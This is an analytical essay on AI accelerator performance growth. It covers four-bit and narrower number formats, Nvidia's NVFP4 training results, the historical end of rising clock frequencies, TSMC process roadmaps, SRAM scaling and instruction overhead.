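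Maskey and colleagues got good results even at one bit. They trained models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters with weights between 1.25 and 8.25 bits wide and left the activations alone. With only the weights narrowed, the cube disappears from the formula for effective parameters, and the effective parameters per bit of memory are proportional to

(1 − e^(−P/γ)) / P

With the fitted γ of 3.32, this gives 0.170 at 4.25 bits and 0.251 at 1.25 bits, a 48 percent advantage for the narrower format. This advantage is weaker evidence than it looks, because the expression falls as P rises whatever the value of γ, so the narrowest width always comes out best under a law of this form. The cubed version has the opposite bias, since it always puts the best width above zero and the data determine only where.

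A direct comparison provides better evidence. Maskey and colleagues used the same amount of data to train three models that take up about the same memory: one with 4 billion 16-bit weights, one with 12 billion 4-bit weights and one with 31 billion 1-bit weights. The 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine of twelve tests. It scored 42.7 percent against 36.0 on one programming test, but did slightly worse on school mathematics, at 45.3 against 48.5. The 1-bit model did better overall because it was larger, but its size also meant that it took roughly 2.6 times as much computation to train as the 4-bit one. It was also slower for a single user, producing 61 tokens per second against 79.

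The same approach works for cached attention data. Huang and colleagues describe a video generator that stores its cache as two-bit numbers, which makes the cache up to seven times smaller and adds less than 4 percent to the delay. Current GPUs have no circuits for unpacking two-bit numbers, so software has to unpack them.

### Obstacles and announcements

Activations and cached attention data contain outliers, and because a two-bit format has only four codes, a single large value can leave the rest of its block with almost no resolution. Narrower operands also do not reduce the space and energy used by the circuits around the multiplier, which sum products, apply scale factors and fetch instructions. Ternary models need special training, in which the developer keeps a high-precision copy of the weights and rounds it at every step, because rounding a finished model to that width does too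 much damage. Kumar and colleagues found that this damage grows with the amount of training data, so rounding after training is least suitable for the heavily trained models that companies deploy.

No large chipmaker seems to have announced arithmetic below four bits for a coming accelerator, though Dally's remark comes closest. Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin is still for FP4, and AMD and Huawei also advertise their newest designs in four-bit formats. Demand for anything narrower may still be low, since the developers of leading models have only recently begun to adopt four-bit weights, as Maskey and colleagues note.

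### What would settle it

One more generation without a narrower format would be weak evidence that the narrowing has stopped. The step to four bits came six years after the step to eight, so even if four bits remained the headline format until 2030, that would only match the longest gap so far. How makers use silicon may give an earlier sign. Blackwell Ultra already has more than the usual twice the throughput in FP4 that it has in FP8. If later chips keep adding FP4 units but support nothing narrower, their designers probably see more to gain from the existing format. Even stronger evidence would be a maker offering two-bit arithmetic and developers not using it.

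The case that formats will shrink below four bits would need a chip whose dense peak in a narrower format is well over twice its FP4 peak. It would also need a large model that uses that format for both weights and activations without needing many more parameters to compensate. Storing weights in two bits but multiplying them as FP4 would speed up some models without raising the chip's peak performance.

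## How much of the four-bit gain has yet to be used?

A chip with a new number format raises peak performance as soon as it ships, but delivered performance rises later, once developers have software that supports the format and training methods they trust. In the past this has taken two to three years. Delivered performance can therefore keep growing for a while after the last new format appears, and much of the gain from FP4 may still be to come.

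### From first chip to first large model

Del Sozzo and colleagues date Nvidia's hardware support for 16-bit arithmetic to 2016 and its tensor cores to 2017. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, an early very large language model trained in 16 bits, came out in 2019. Hopper added FP8 in 2022, and DeepSeek-V3, the best-known early model trained in FP8, came out in December 2024. By September 2025, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* described FP8 training as widely adopted. Blackwell added FP4 in 2024. The first model with more than 100 billion parameters that a developer has reported training in FP4 appears to be the one in Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

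Developers started serving models with four-bit weights sooner. Huang and colleagues give the example of GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its many sub-networks (the experts) for each token. The experts hold over 90 percent of its parameters, and OpenAI trained them to work in MXFP4, so the 120-billion-parameter version fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. DeepSeek-V4 has four-bit expert weights too. Both developers used quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights at every step but can still multiply in a wider format, so it may speed up only the finished model.

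Models labeled as four-bit rarely use four bits throughout. In the NVFP4 version of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, Nvidia stored most of the experts in four bits but kept attention in BF16 and several other parts in FP8. The file shrank from 1,121 to 352 gigabytes, which works out to about 5 bits per parameter. Hopper chips have no FP4 units, so they multiply the model's four-bit weights by 16-bit activations, which saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

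### Nvidia's training experiments

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* still has the most complete public comparison of four-bit and eight-bit training. Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. In the NVFP4 run, the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks stayed in BF16, which kept 16 percent of the linear layers (those that multiply by a grid of weights) out of four-bit. Attention, the output layer and the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers) also kept at least 16 bits, and the master copy of the weights stayed in FP32.

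For most of the run, the NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1 percent above the FP8 model's. The gap widened to slightly over 1.5 percent near the end, when Nvidia lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights. Test scores were similar overall. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62. The NVFP4 model scored higher on multilingual tests (80.2 against 77.9) and lower on programming (56.7 against 59.5). Nvidia suspects the programming gap is noise, in which case the multilingual gap could be too.

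Nvidia needed several techniques to get this far. One was stochastic rounding, which rounds a number up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the original number. FP4 can represent 2 and 3 but not 2.6, so 2.6 becomes 3 in 60 percent of cases and 2 in the rest. Nvidia applied this only to the gradients, the numbers that determine how to correct each weight, because ordinary rounding biases them. It also used random Hadamard transforms, which mix the numbers in a group so that an outlier is spread over all of them. It scaled the weights in squares of 16 by 16 so that they round to the same values when the software transposes the matrix to compute gradients. Removing any of these techniques partway through training made the loss worse. With every linear layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose sharply instead of falling.

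Blackwell runs NVFP4 and MXFP4 at the same speed, but models trained with NVFP4 reach a lower loss. When Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in each format, the final loss was about 1.5 percent above BF16's with NVFP4 and 2.5 percent above it with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 1.36 trillion tokens to match NVFP4's loss, so MXFP4's coarser scale factors reduce its effective training speed by about a quarter (1 / 1.36 ≈ 0.74).

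The same numbers give a rough price for NVFP4's own gap. If one percentage point of loss costs 36 percent more tokens, then 1.5 points cost

1.36^1.5 ≈ 1.59

or 59 percent more. A developer who cares only about loss would keep about 4 / 1.59 ≈ 2.5 of NVFP4's fourfold peak advantage over BF16. This assumes that every point costs the same, though later ones usually cost more. On the other hand, the test scores suggest that developers may not need to close the gap at all.

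Nvidia has since trained much larger models this way. Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, and Nvidia trained it on 25 trillion tokens with the last 15 percent of the network in BF16. By the end, the gradients for 7 percent of the parameters were exactly zero. Tests on a smaller model in the same family found about three times as many zeros with NVFP4 as with BF16, because FP4 rounds very small gradients to zero. Nvidia tried moving Nemotron 3 Super to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved but the test scores did not, so Nvidia finished training in NVFP4.

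*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an even larger run, with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. For comparison, Nvidia switched copies of the model to BF16 at three points and trained each on another 74 billion tokens, rather than training a separate model entirely in BF16. The NVFP4 loss was on average less than 0.4 percent higher than that of the copies, a smaller gap than in Nvidia's smaller models. This figure may understate the gap with a model trained entirely in BF16, because in two of the three tests the difference was larger at the end of the BF16 training than at the start.

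The Ultra run also diverged twice. Nvidia traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to a change that made the software add up some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. It never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion. Switching everything to BF16 did not help, so FP4 was probably not the immediate cause, though it could have done damage earlier. Nvidia went back to an earlier checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate and cut the run short at 20 trillion tokens.

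These results sit awkwardly with the scaling law of Kim and colleagues, which favours eight bits in training runs above about 5 × 10²² operations. Ultra uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter and token, its training took

6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations

But Nvidia didn't train an MXFP8 version of Ultra either, so the run can't show whether four-bit training was the cheaper way to reach Ultra's final loss.

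### Smaller studies and a failed run

Almost all of this evidence comes from the company that sells the chips, and the other studies are much smaller. The largest model in *TetraJet-v2* (2025) had 370 million parameters and was trained on 212 billion tokens, which took about one fourteen-thousandth of the computation used to train Ultra. The experiments in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) used 60 billion tokens and one server with eight Blackwell GPUs.

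*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports that such short runs can mislead. The study is only partly independent, since its authors work at Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat. They combined the best parts of several training recipes and tested the result over 1 trillion tokens. With the last 15 percent of layers in BF16, the final loss was less than 1.2 percent above that of a BF16 run for an 8-billion-parameter model, and less than 0.81 percent above it for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. With every layer in NVFP4, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens.

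A 60-billion-token experiment would have missed that failure. Agrusa and colleagues point out that a close variant of their recipe had worked without high-precision layers on small models in short runs. They also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. The delay makes sense if, as Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* explains, rounding errors build up over layers and training steps. The delay also helps explain why adoption takes years, because only long, expensive runs can show whether a method is safe.

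### From faster multiplication to faster training

A reliable four-bit method still speeds up a training run by less than it speeds up the multiplications. Suppose that matrix multiplication takes 90 percent of the training time and that a new format doubles its speed. The total time falls from 1 to

0.1 + 0.9 / 2 = 0.55

and the whole run is 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

Sensitive layers reduce this further. The table below starts from a run in FP8 and assumes these layers take 15 percent of the matrix multiplication time. The right-hand column is for chips like Blackwell Ultra, which run FP4 at three times the FP8 rate.

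| Sensitive layers | Speed-up if FP4 is 2× FP8 | Speed-up if FP4 is 3× FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Move to FP4 as well | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Stay in eight bits | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Return to BF16 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The 1.9-fold gain in Nvidia's training benchmark, where the format and the chip both changed, fits the right-hand column.

Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports a more modest result. On B200 chips, the best of three narrow formats trained 8-billion-parameter models up to 1.6 times as fast as BF16, although FP4's peak is four times BF16's. Let t be the share of the BF16 training time that gets the full fourfold speed-up. Then

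1 / (1 − t + t/4) = 1.6

gives t = 0.5. So even if NVFP4 was the fastest of the three, the gain was no larger than if half of the training time had benefited fully and the other half not at all.

Attention is probably part of the explanation. In a training recipe for the MaxText software library, Nvidia uses NVFP4 only in the feed-forward layers, because the exponential function inside attention amplifies rounding errors. Keeping attention in BF16 sacrifices little speed in the Nemotron models, since few of their layers use it (6 of 62 blocks in the 12-billion-parameter model), but conventional language models have attention in every layer. The chip also spends time rounding the activations before each multiplication. Huang and colleagues note that this can take an extra trip through main memory unless the software merges it with a neighbouring step. Better software and methods could recover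 some of these losses on chips that developers already own. Nvidia has said it plans to extend NVFP4 to attention and to the traffic between chips.

### The format decides how big each generation looks

How much developers gain from a new chip also depends on whether they train in BF16 or FP4. In BF16, Blackwell's peak performance is 2.5 times the H100's, and Rubin's finer manufacturing process might double that, for a total gain of about 5 times. Moving from BF16 on the H100 to NVFP4 on Rubin raises peak training performance from 0.99 to 35 petaFLOPS, a factor of 35.

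Few developers will make that whole jump at once, since many already train in FP8. For them, moving from Blackwell to Rubin raises peak performance about 3.4-fold if they stay in FP8 and sevenfold if they also switch to NVFP4. Assuming the wrong format therefore puts a forecast of peak performance off by a factor of two, which is as much as chips gain in 1.4 to 2.4 years at constant precision.

A company that finds four bits too risky for its most expensive model this year can also switch next year on the same chips. After that, later chip generations will bring it only their constant-precision gains unless a narrower format arrives. Most leading developers don't publish the formats they train in, so it is hard to tell how many have already switched, and the unused part of the gain could be smaller than it appears from published information.

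### More silicon for four-bit arithmetic

Designers can also raise FP4 performance without a new format by devoting more of the chip to it. For Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the B300, Nvidia raised the FP4 rate from 10 petaFLOPS to 15 and left the FP8 and BF16 rates unchanged, so FP4 now runs three times as fast as FP8 instead of twice. This also raises the chip's TPP, the measure that US export rules use. Keeping the extra units busy takes 1.5 times as many bytes of operands per second as FP8 does, unless the chip reuses each operand more often.

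Rubin has not clearly continued this. Nvidia rates it at 35 petaFLOPS of NVFP4 for training and 50 for inference, compared with about 17 for FP8. The four-bit rate is therefore 2.1 times the FP8 rate for training, which is back to roughly the usual doubling, and 2.9 times for inference. The inference figure probably includes speedups that work only on trained models, such as skipping operations. If so, it isn't comparable with Blackwell Ultra's dense figure of 15 petaFLOPS.

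Shifting chip area to FP4 gives a one-time gain because the area is limited. FP4 multipliers are at best about a quarter of the size of FP8 ones, so replacing FP8 multipliers with them would allow an FP4-to-FP8 throughput ratio of about 4. Blackwell Ultra is already at 3, and the remaining factor of 4/3 equals between seven months and a year of growth at constant precision.

Designers could go further by removing the wider formats altogether, but current training recipes still need them for the sensitive layers. Under the table's assumptions, keeping those layers in eight bits would limit training to 4.3 times its FP8 speed, even if the FP4 units were infinitely fast.

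## What happened when clock frequencies stopped rising?

Chip designers have lost a major source of performance growth before. From 1986 to 2003, the clock rate of leading processors rose by almost 40 percent a year, and existing programs ran faster without anyone rewriting them. Clock rates then stopped rising because designers could no longer lower the voltage.

### Dennard's rule

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on the gate lets current flow through the channel beneath. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out that if engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by the same factor, and multiply the concentration of added impurities by it, the electric field inside stays the same and the small transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the large one. The IBM team checked this on two transistors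 that differed in size by a factor of five, and the smaller one's current curves looked much like the larger one's when drawn at a fifth of the scale.

The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (the charge the circuit moves per volt), V is the voltage and f is the frequency. A new manufacturing process traditionally divided lengths by about 1.4, which halves the area of each transistor. Capacitance then falls by 1.4, and the transistor switches 1.4 times as fast. If the voltage falls by 1.4 as well, the power per transistor changes by

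(1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² × 1.4 ≈ 1/2

Twice as many transistors fit into the same area and each uses half the power, so power per unit of area stays constant. Dennard and colleagues called the cooling problem "essentially unchanged", even though each transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast and the chip can therefore do 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times as many switching operations per second.

Now suppose the voltage stays where it was:

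(1/1.4) × 1² × 1.4 = 1

Each transistor uses as much power as before, but twice as many fit in the same area, so power per unit of area doubles. If the cooling can't remove the extra heat, designers have to lower the frequency or leave part of the chip idle. The table shows what one generation of shrinking then yields on a chip of fixed size.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, slower clock | Voltage fixed, part of chip idle |
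|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 2× | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Frequency | 1.4× | 1.4× | 0.7× | 1× |
| Share in use | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Power | 1× | 2× | 1× | 1× |
| Switching operations per second | 2.8× | 2.8× | 1.4× | 1.4× |

At constant power, shrinking still helps, but each generation yields a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.8.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor conducts properly once its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, some current still flows, falling tenfold for every fixed step down in gate voltage. The size of that step depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't reduce it. At room temperature, the step is at least 60 millivolts. Dennard and colleagues had already identified this in 1974 as one way their scaling failed.

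Take a threshold of 0.4 volts, as in their smaller transistor, and a step of 0.1 volts. With the gate at zero, the current that still leaks through is four steps, or 10,000 times, below the current at the threshold. Dividing the threshold by 1.4 brings it to about 0.286 volts and raises the leakage by a factor of

10^((0.4 − 0.286) / 0.1) ≈ 14

The next shrink would raise it more than sixfold again. Designers can't avoid this by lowering only the supply voltage, because the gap between the supply and threshold voltages drives the current, and a smaller gap makes the switch slower.

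The larger transistor in the 1974 experiment had a threshold of about 2 volts, so this kind of leakage was negligible at first. Supply voltages later fell from 5 volts to just under 1 volt in about twenty years, and by then leakage accounted for a large part of the power chips used. By 2011 designers were aiming to keep it to 25 percent of a chip's total power, and in fast chips it could reach 50 percent.

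Real processors had never followed the rule closely. They stayed at 5 volts until transistor features shrank to 0.6 micrometres, and afterwards the voltage fell only about as fast as the square root of feature size. Designers also raised clock rates faster than transistors sped up, by splitting each instruction into shorter steps. Between Intel's 80386 of 1985 and its Pentium 4, features shrank 16-fold while the frequency rose 200-fold. Shorter steps and better circuits must have accounted for most of the remaining factor of 12. Power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold by 2005, so the industry had been using up its cooling capacity as well as its room to lower voltage.

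### The slowdown in numbers

The usual reference for the slowdown is *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the first chapter of the textbook *Computer Architecture* by Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2025). The chapter tracks the performance of the fastest processors on the SPEC integer benchmark, a set of ordinary programs. The doubling times in this section are calculated from its growth rates.

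| Period | Clock rate, growth per year | Benchmark performance, growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | under 15% | 22–25% | 3.1–3.5 years |
| 1986–2003 | almost 40% | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | about 0 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | about 0 | under 12% | over 6 years |
| 2015–2022 | about 0 | 9% | 8 years |

Intel's top server chip ran at 3.2 billion cycles per second (3.2 gigahertz) in 2003, and so did the one in the textbook's chart for 2022. The newer chip can briefly reach 5.1 gigahertz when it is cool enough, but even these peak speeds have risen by only 2 percent a year since 2011. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also gives power as the main reason for the plateau.

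On a logarithmic scale, rising clock rates supplied nearly four fifths of the growth in performance between 1986 and 2003. Their share was about half on the same scale over the forty years covered by *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (Hennessy, 2019). That paper attributes a factor of about 4 to wider numbers, 10 to 20 to running instructions in parallel, 32 to multiple cores (complete processors on one chip) and about 1,300 to the rise in clock rate from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz. The wider numbers are a precedent for the end of shrinking formats, though in the opposite direction, since general-purpose processors gained speed by going from 8 bits to 64 until those gains ran out too.

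Forecasting errors grew gradually after clock frequencies stopped rising. A forecast that extended the trend of 52 percent a year from 2003 would have been too high by a factor of (1.52 / 1.23)⁵ ≈ 2.9 after five years. By 2022 it would have been too high by a factor of about 190, because growth slowed twice more. Recent growth may not be exponential. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fits 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024 with a straight line that rises by about 1.1 points a year, so the percentage growth shrinks over time.

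### What Intel expected

Intel's forecasts of its own clock rates were first too low and then too high.

| Made in | For | Forecast (gigahertz) | Outcome (gigahertz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1996 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 1989 | 2000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1996 | 2000 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1996 | 2006 | 4 | about 3 |
| 2001 | Lifetime of the Pentium 4 design | 10 | 3.8 |
| 2003 | Tejas, the planned successor | 7 or more | cancelled |

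The 1989 forecasts imply growth of 14 percent a year after 1996, about the same rate as before 1986. The 1996 forecasts, which assumed rapid growth until 2000 and slower growth afterwards, came closest. *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4* (Grevstad, 2001) reports that Paul Otellini, then an Intel executive vice president, gave the 10-gigahertz figure at a developer conference where he also showed a 3.5-gigahertz prototype.

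Outside observers agreed with him. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* predicted 8 to 10 gigahertz within five years, based on Intel's manufacturing plans and on how far the previous design had scaled. Going from 2 to 10 gigahertz in five years requires 38 percent annual growth, almost exactly the trend since 1986. The forecast allowed for a supply of only 0.85 volts. Voltages did fall below 1 volt, but frequencies didn't rise as predicted.

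The 2002 update of the ITRS, the industry's joint roadmap, still projected clock rates through 2016. The chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* later combined historical data up to 1999 with roadmap figures from 2001 onwards, so more than half of its span after 1990 is forecast.

Intel was late to recognize that clock frequencies would stop rising. It unveiled its Tejas processor in early 2003, when mainstream chips were just passing 3 gigahertz, according to the hardware site TechSpot, and cancelled it on May 7, 2004, according to TweakTown, another hardware site. Intel had better information than anyone about its future chips, yet about a year before the cancellation it still had not foreseen the plateau. This is a reason for caution about Dally's expectation that number formats will go below four bits, even if he has seen the designs.

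### More cores, then specialised chips

Intel's first answer was to put several slower, more efficient cores on each chip. The hardware arrived quickly, with core counts rising from 2005, but the benefits depended on the program. If 10 percent of a task has to run in sequence, eight cores make it

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/8) ≈ 4.7

times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. Programs that split easily into independent parts gained the most. Software that ran as one long sequence gained little, and for many other programs developers had to do substantial rewriting to get any benefit.

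Extra cores also use power. *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) combined models of transistors, single cores and multicore chips to estimate how much adding cores could improve performance. It projected that 21 percent of a fixed-size chip would have to stay off at the 22-nanometre generation, and more than half at 8 nanometres. By 2024, common parallel programs would run only 7.9 times as fast on average, compared with 32 times if performance had doubled in each of the five generations.

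The dark-silicon forecast assumed a fixed power budget for each chip, but makers have since raised it, which postpones the problem without making the arithmetic more efficient. Dally's figures for 2012 to 2024, a 5,000-fold gain in performance and a 1,250-fold gain in performance per watt, imply that power per chip rose about fourfold. Some recent chips from Intel and Nvidia draw close to 1,000 watts and need liquid cooling.

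When clock frequencies stopped rising, chip designers turned to specialisation to improve performance. On a 7-nanometre process, adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes about 50 times as much energy as adding two 8-bit integers. A chip built for one kind of task can use narrow numbers where they suffice and put the energy saved towards more arithmetic units. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* estimates that such a chip can have between 10 and 1,000 times as many of these units as a conventional processor. Narrower number formats are therefore one way to improve performance without raising clock frequencies. The change took time, and Nvidia's tensor cores appeared only in 2017, thirteen years after Intel cancelled its Tejas processor.

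### How good is the comparison?

Early transistors had threshold voltages far above what they needed to switch off, and 32-bit numbers were far more precise than neural networks need. Engineers used up this excess by lowering voltage and bit width step by step, and further reductions became harder.

Voltage and bit width have lower limits for different reasons. The 60-millivolt step that limits voltage follows from the physics of heat, so software cannot change it. Engineers found ways to improve transistors without lowering the voltage much, including strained silicon, metal gates and transistors with multiple gates, according to Intel's Mark Bohr, quoted by the chip company Rambus. But these did not bring back the old rise in clock rates. The limit on bit width depends on how much accuracy a model loses, and better algorithms have already lowered the best width for arithmetic from 7 or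 8 bits to 4. At most two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then to 1.

An end to shrinking number formats would probably do less damage than the end of rising clock frequencies did. Three halvings in twelve years, each doubling peak performance, amount to about 19 percent a year, against almost 40 percent for the clock in its best period. The end of voltage scaling also made every later transistor shrink less valuable, whereas dies, packages and manufacturing processes can keep improving at their own pace if formats stay at four bits. The main exception is memory traffic, which narrower numbers reduce directly. Developers would also notice the change less, because they have always had to adapt their software to benefit from a new format, while a faster clock sped up existing software without changes.

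After clock frequencies stopped rising, performance growth depended on the workload. For general-purpose processors, it fell from 52 percent a year to 23 percent and then 9 percent. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications that can run side by side, so they could use almost any number of slow arithmetic units. Nvidia's A100, for example, has a clock rate less than half that of a 2003 server chip. The MIT group found that dense 16-bit performance in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs grew by 62 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, faster than processors had improved even before 2003. However, the GPU figure is based on peak rates, which overstate a chip's performance more than benchmark results do. Whether AI chips can make another such switch depends on how much more growth their other sources can provide.

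## What can still improve within a single die?

Besides number formats, three sources of growth in Dally's breakdown work within a single die, or piece of silicon: process technology, complex instructions and sparsity. *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) listed logarithmic numbers, sparsity, better memory and communication circuits, and finer manufacturing as ways to keep doubling GPU performance. The room left for improvement varies greatly among these.

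### Finer manufacturing processes

A finer process fits more transistors into the same area and cuts the energy that each one uses. Dally attributes a factor of 3 to the move from the 28-nanometre process of Nvidia's 2012 chip to the 4-nanometre process of Blackwell in 2024, measured in performance per watt. That works out to

3^(1/12) ≈ 1.10

or about 10 percent a year, which doubles performance in about seven and a half years.

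The process names suggest a much bigger change, a factor of 7 from 28 nm to 4 nm. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally said that these numbers are "a little bit made up". He prefers to look at the metal pitch, the distance from one wire to the next, which shrank by slightly less than a factor of 3 over the same period. In two dimensions, that allows at most nine times as many wires and transistors per unit of area, not the 49 times implied by the names.

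The "3-nanometre" in a chip process's name does not have to match the size of any part of the chip. In N3E, the main 3-nanometre process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the transistor gates are 48 nanometres apart and the tightest wires are 23 nanometres apart, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead*.

TSMC makes Nvidia's data-centre chips, so its roadmap shows roughly what Nvidia can expect. The table lists the gains from each process, as stated by TSMC or reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*. A designer can choose the gain in the speed column, the gain in the power column, or part of each.

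| Process | Compared with | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Logic density | Chip density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | up to +30% | −55% | 3× | – |
| N5 | N7 | +15% | −30% | – | – |
| N3E | N5 | +18% | −34% | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| N2 | N3E | +15% | −30% | – | over 1.15× |
| N2P | N3E | +18% | −36% | 1.2× | 1.15× |
| A16 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | – | up to 1.10× |
| A14 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.23× | 1.2× |

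N2 entered volume production in 2025, TSMC aimed to have A16 ready in 2026, and it plans to start producing A14 in 2028. (The A in the newer names stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 is nominally 1.4 nanometres.)

These figures allow a rough forecast for a die of fixed size. Blackwell's 4-nanometre process is an improved version of N5, and the steps from N5 through N3E and N2 to A14 multiply chip density by

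1.3 × 1.15 × 1.2 ≈ 1.8

If the clock rate stays the same, the die can do about 1.8 times as many operations per second and will use less power. If designers instead use the whole gain to raise the clock rate, throughput rises by another factor of 1.18 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.6, for a total of about 2.8. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, so the die's total power rises by a factor of 1.8, in proportion to the number of transistors. A die limited to today's power would have between 1.8 and 2.8 times today's throughput.

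Nvidia moved to the N5 family with the H100 in 2022. If its first A14 chips arrive in 2029, a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 over those seven years works out to 9 to 16 percent a year.

Real accelerators may get less than this. TSMC's power savings for N7 and N5 alone imply that performance per watt rose by a factor of 1/0.45 × 1/0.70 ≈ 3.2 between 16 and 5 nanometres, but Dally's factor of 3 covers the longer span from 28 to 5 nanometres. Part of the difference probably arose because designers used some of the savings to raise clock rates, which uses more energy. TSMC's figures are also best cases for particular test circuits.

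Gianfagna (2024), in *TSMC Unveils the World's Most Advanced Logic Technology at IEDM*, reports a far larger gain, a more than 140-fold improvement in energy efficiency from 28 nanometres to N2. Multiplying TSMC's stated savings from 16 nanometres to N2 gives a factor of about 7, so the step from 28 to 16 nanometres would have had to supply the remaining factor of 20. The 140-fold figure presumably includes gains from better chip designs or narrower number formats, so using it to forecast process gains would be a mistake.

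The steps after A14 look smaller. TSMC (2026) describes A13, planned for 2029, as a direct shrink of A14 that saves 6 percent of the area. If the names were actual lengths, going from 1.4 to 1.3 nanometres would save 14 percent of the area. Much of the gain in A16, and in a variant of A14 called A12, comes from moving the power wires to the back of the chip. This move leaves more room for signal wires on the front, but it can only be made once. Dally said at his lecture that Nvidia sees diminishing returns from future semiconductor processes.

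### Memory cells that have stopped shrinking

The gap between logic density and chip density in the table comes mostly from SRAM, the fast memory on the die that holds numbers close to the arithmetic units. SRAM stores each bit in a small circuit called a cell. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reports that the cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres in N3E, the same as in N5. In N3B, an earlier version of the 3-nanometre process, the cell was only 5 percent smaller than in N5.

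TSMC's 2-nanometre SRAM cell is the same size again, at 0.021 square micrometres. *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025) describes how TSMC still raised its overall SRAM density by 10 percent, to 38.1 million bits per square millimetre, by saving space around the cells. The new transistors leak less when they are off, so 512 cells can share one read-out wire instead of 256, and the memory needs fewer of the circuits at the ends of those wires. Intel's densest cell in its competing 18A process is the same size as TSMC's.

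WikiChip Fuse illustrates the effect with a hypothetical chip of 10 billion transistors, 40 percent of them in SRAM:

| Process | Whole die (mm²) | SRAM (mm²) | SRAM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 | 255 | 45 | 18% |
| N5 | 56 | 12.6 | 23% |
| N3 | 44 | 12.6 | 29% |

If the cells never shrank again, shrinking the logic to nothing would reduce this die only from 44 to 12.6 square millimetres, a factor of 3.5.

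TSMC's chip density figures assume a die with 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analogue circuits, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*. For N3E, where logic is 1.6 times as dense, the same circuits would take up

0.5 / 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 ≈ 0.81

of the old area if nothing else shrank. The density gain is then 1 / 0.81 ≈ 1.2, a little below the 1.3 that TSMC states. The figures for A14 look better. Tom's Hardware gives a gain of about 20 percent for mixed designs and 23 percent for logic, so for the same mix of circuits, the SRAM and analogue parts would together have to become about 17 percent denser. SRAM may therefore be shrinking again, though much more slowly than it once did.

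Narrower formats used to compensate for SRAM cells that barely shrank. When numbers went from eight bits to four, the same SRAM could hold almost twice as many of them. If formats stay at four bits, keeping twice as many numbers near a die's arithmetic units will take nearly twice the SRAM area.

### Instruction overhead

A processor has to fetch and decode each instruction and read its operands. Dally estimates that this overhead takes about 30 picojoules on a GPU, with all figures scaled to a 45-nanometre process. The arithmetic in a 16-bit multiply-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so almost all the energy for that instruction goes to overhead. Nvidia reduced the overhead by giving each instruction more arithmetic to do. The last three columns below are calculated from Dally's energy figures.

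| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | With overhead (pJ) | Overhead's share | Total per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 95% | 15.8 |
| Dot product of four pairs | 8 | 6 | 36 | 83% | 4.5 |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 128 | 110 | 140 | 21% | 1.1 |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | – | 160 | 190 | 16% | – |

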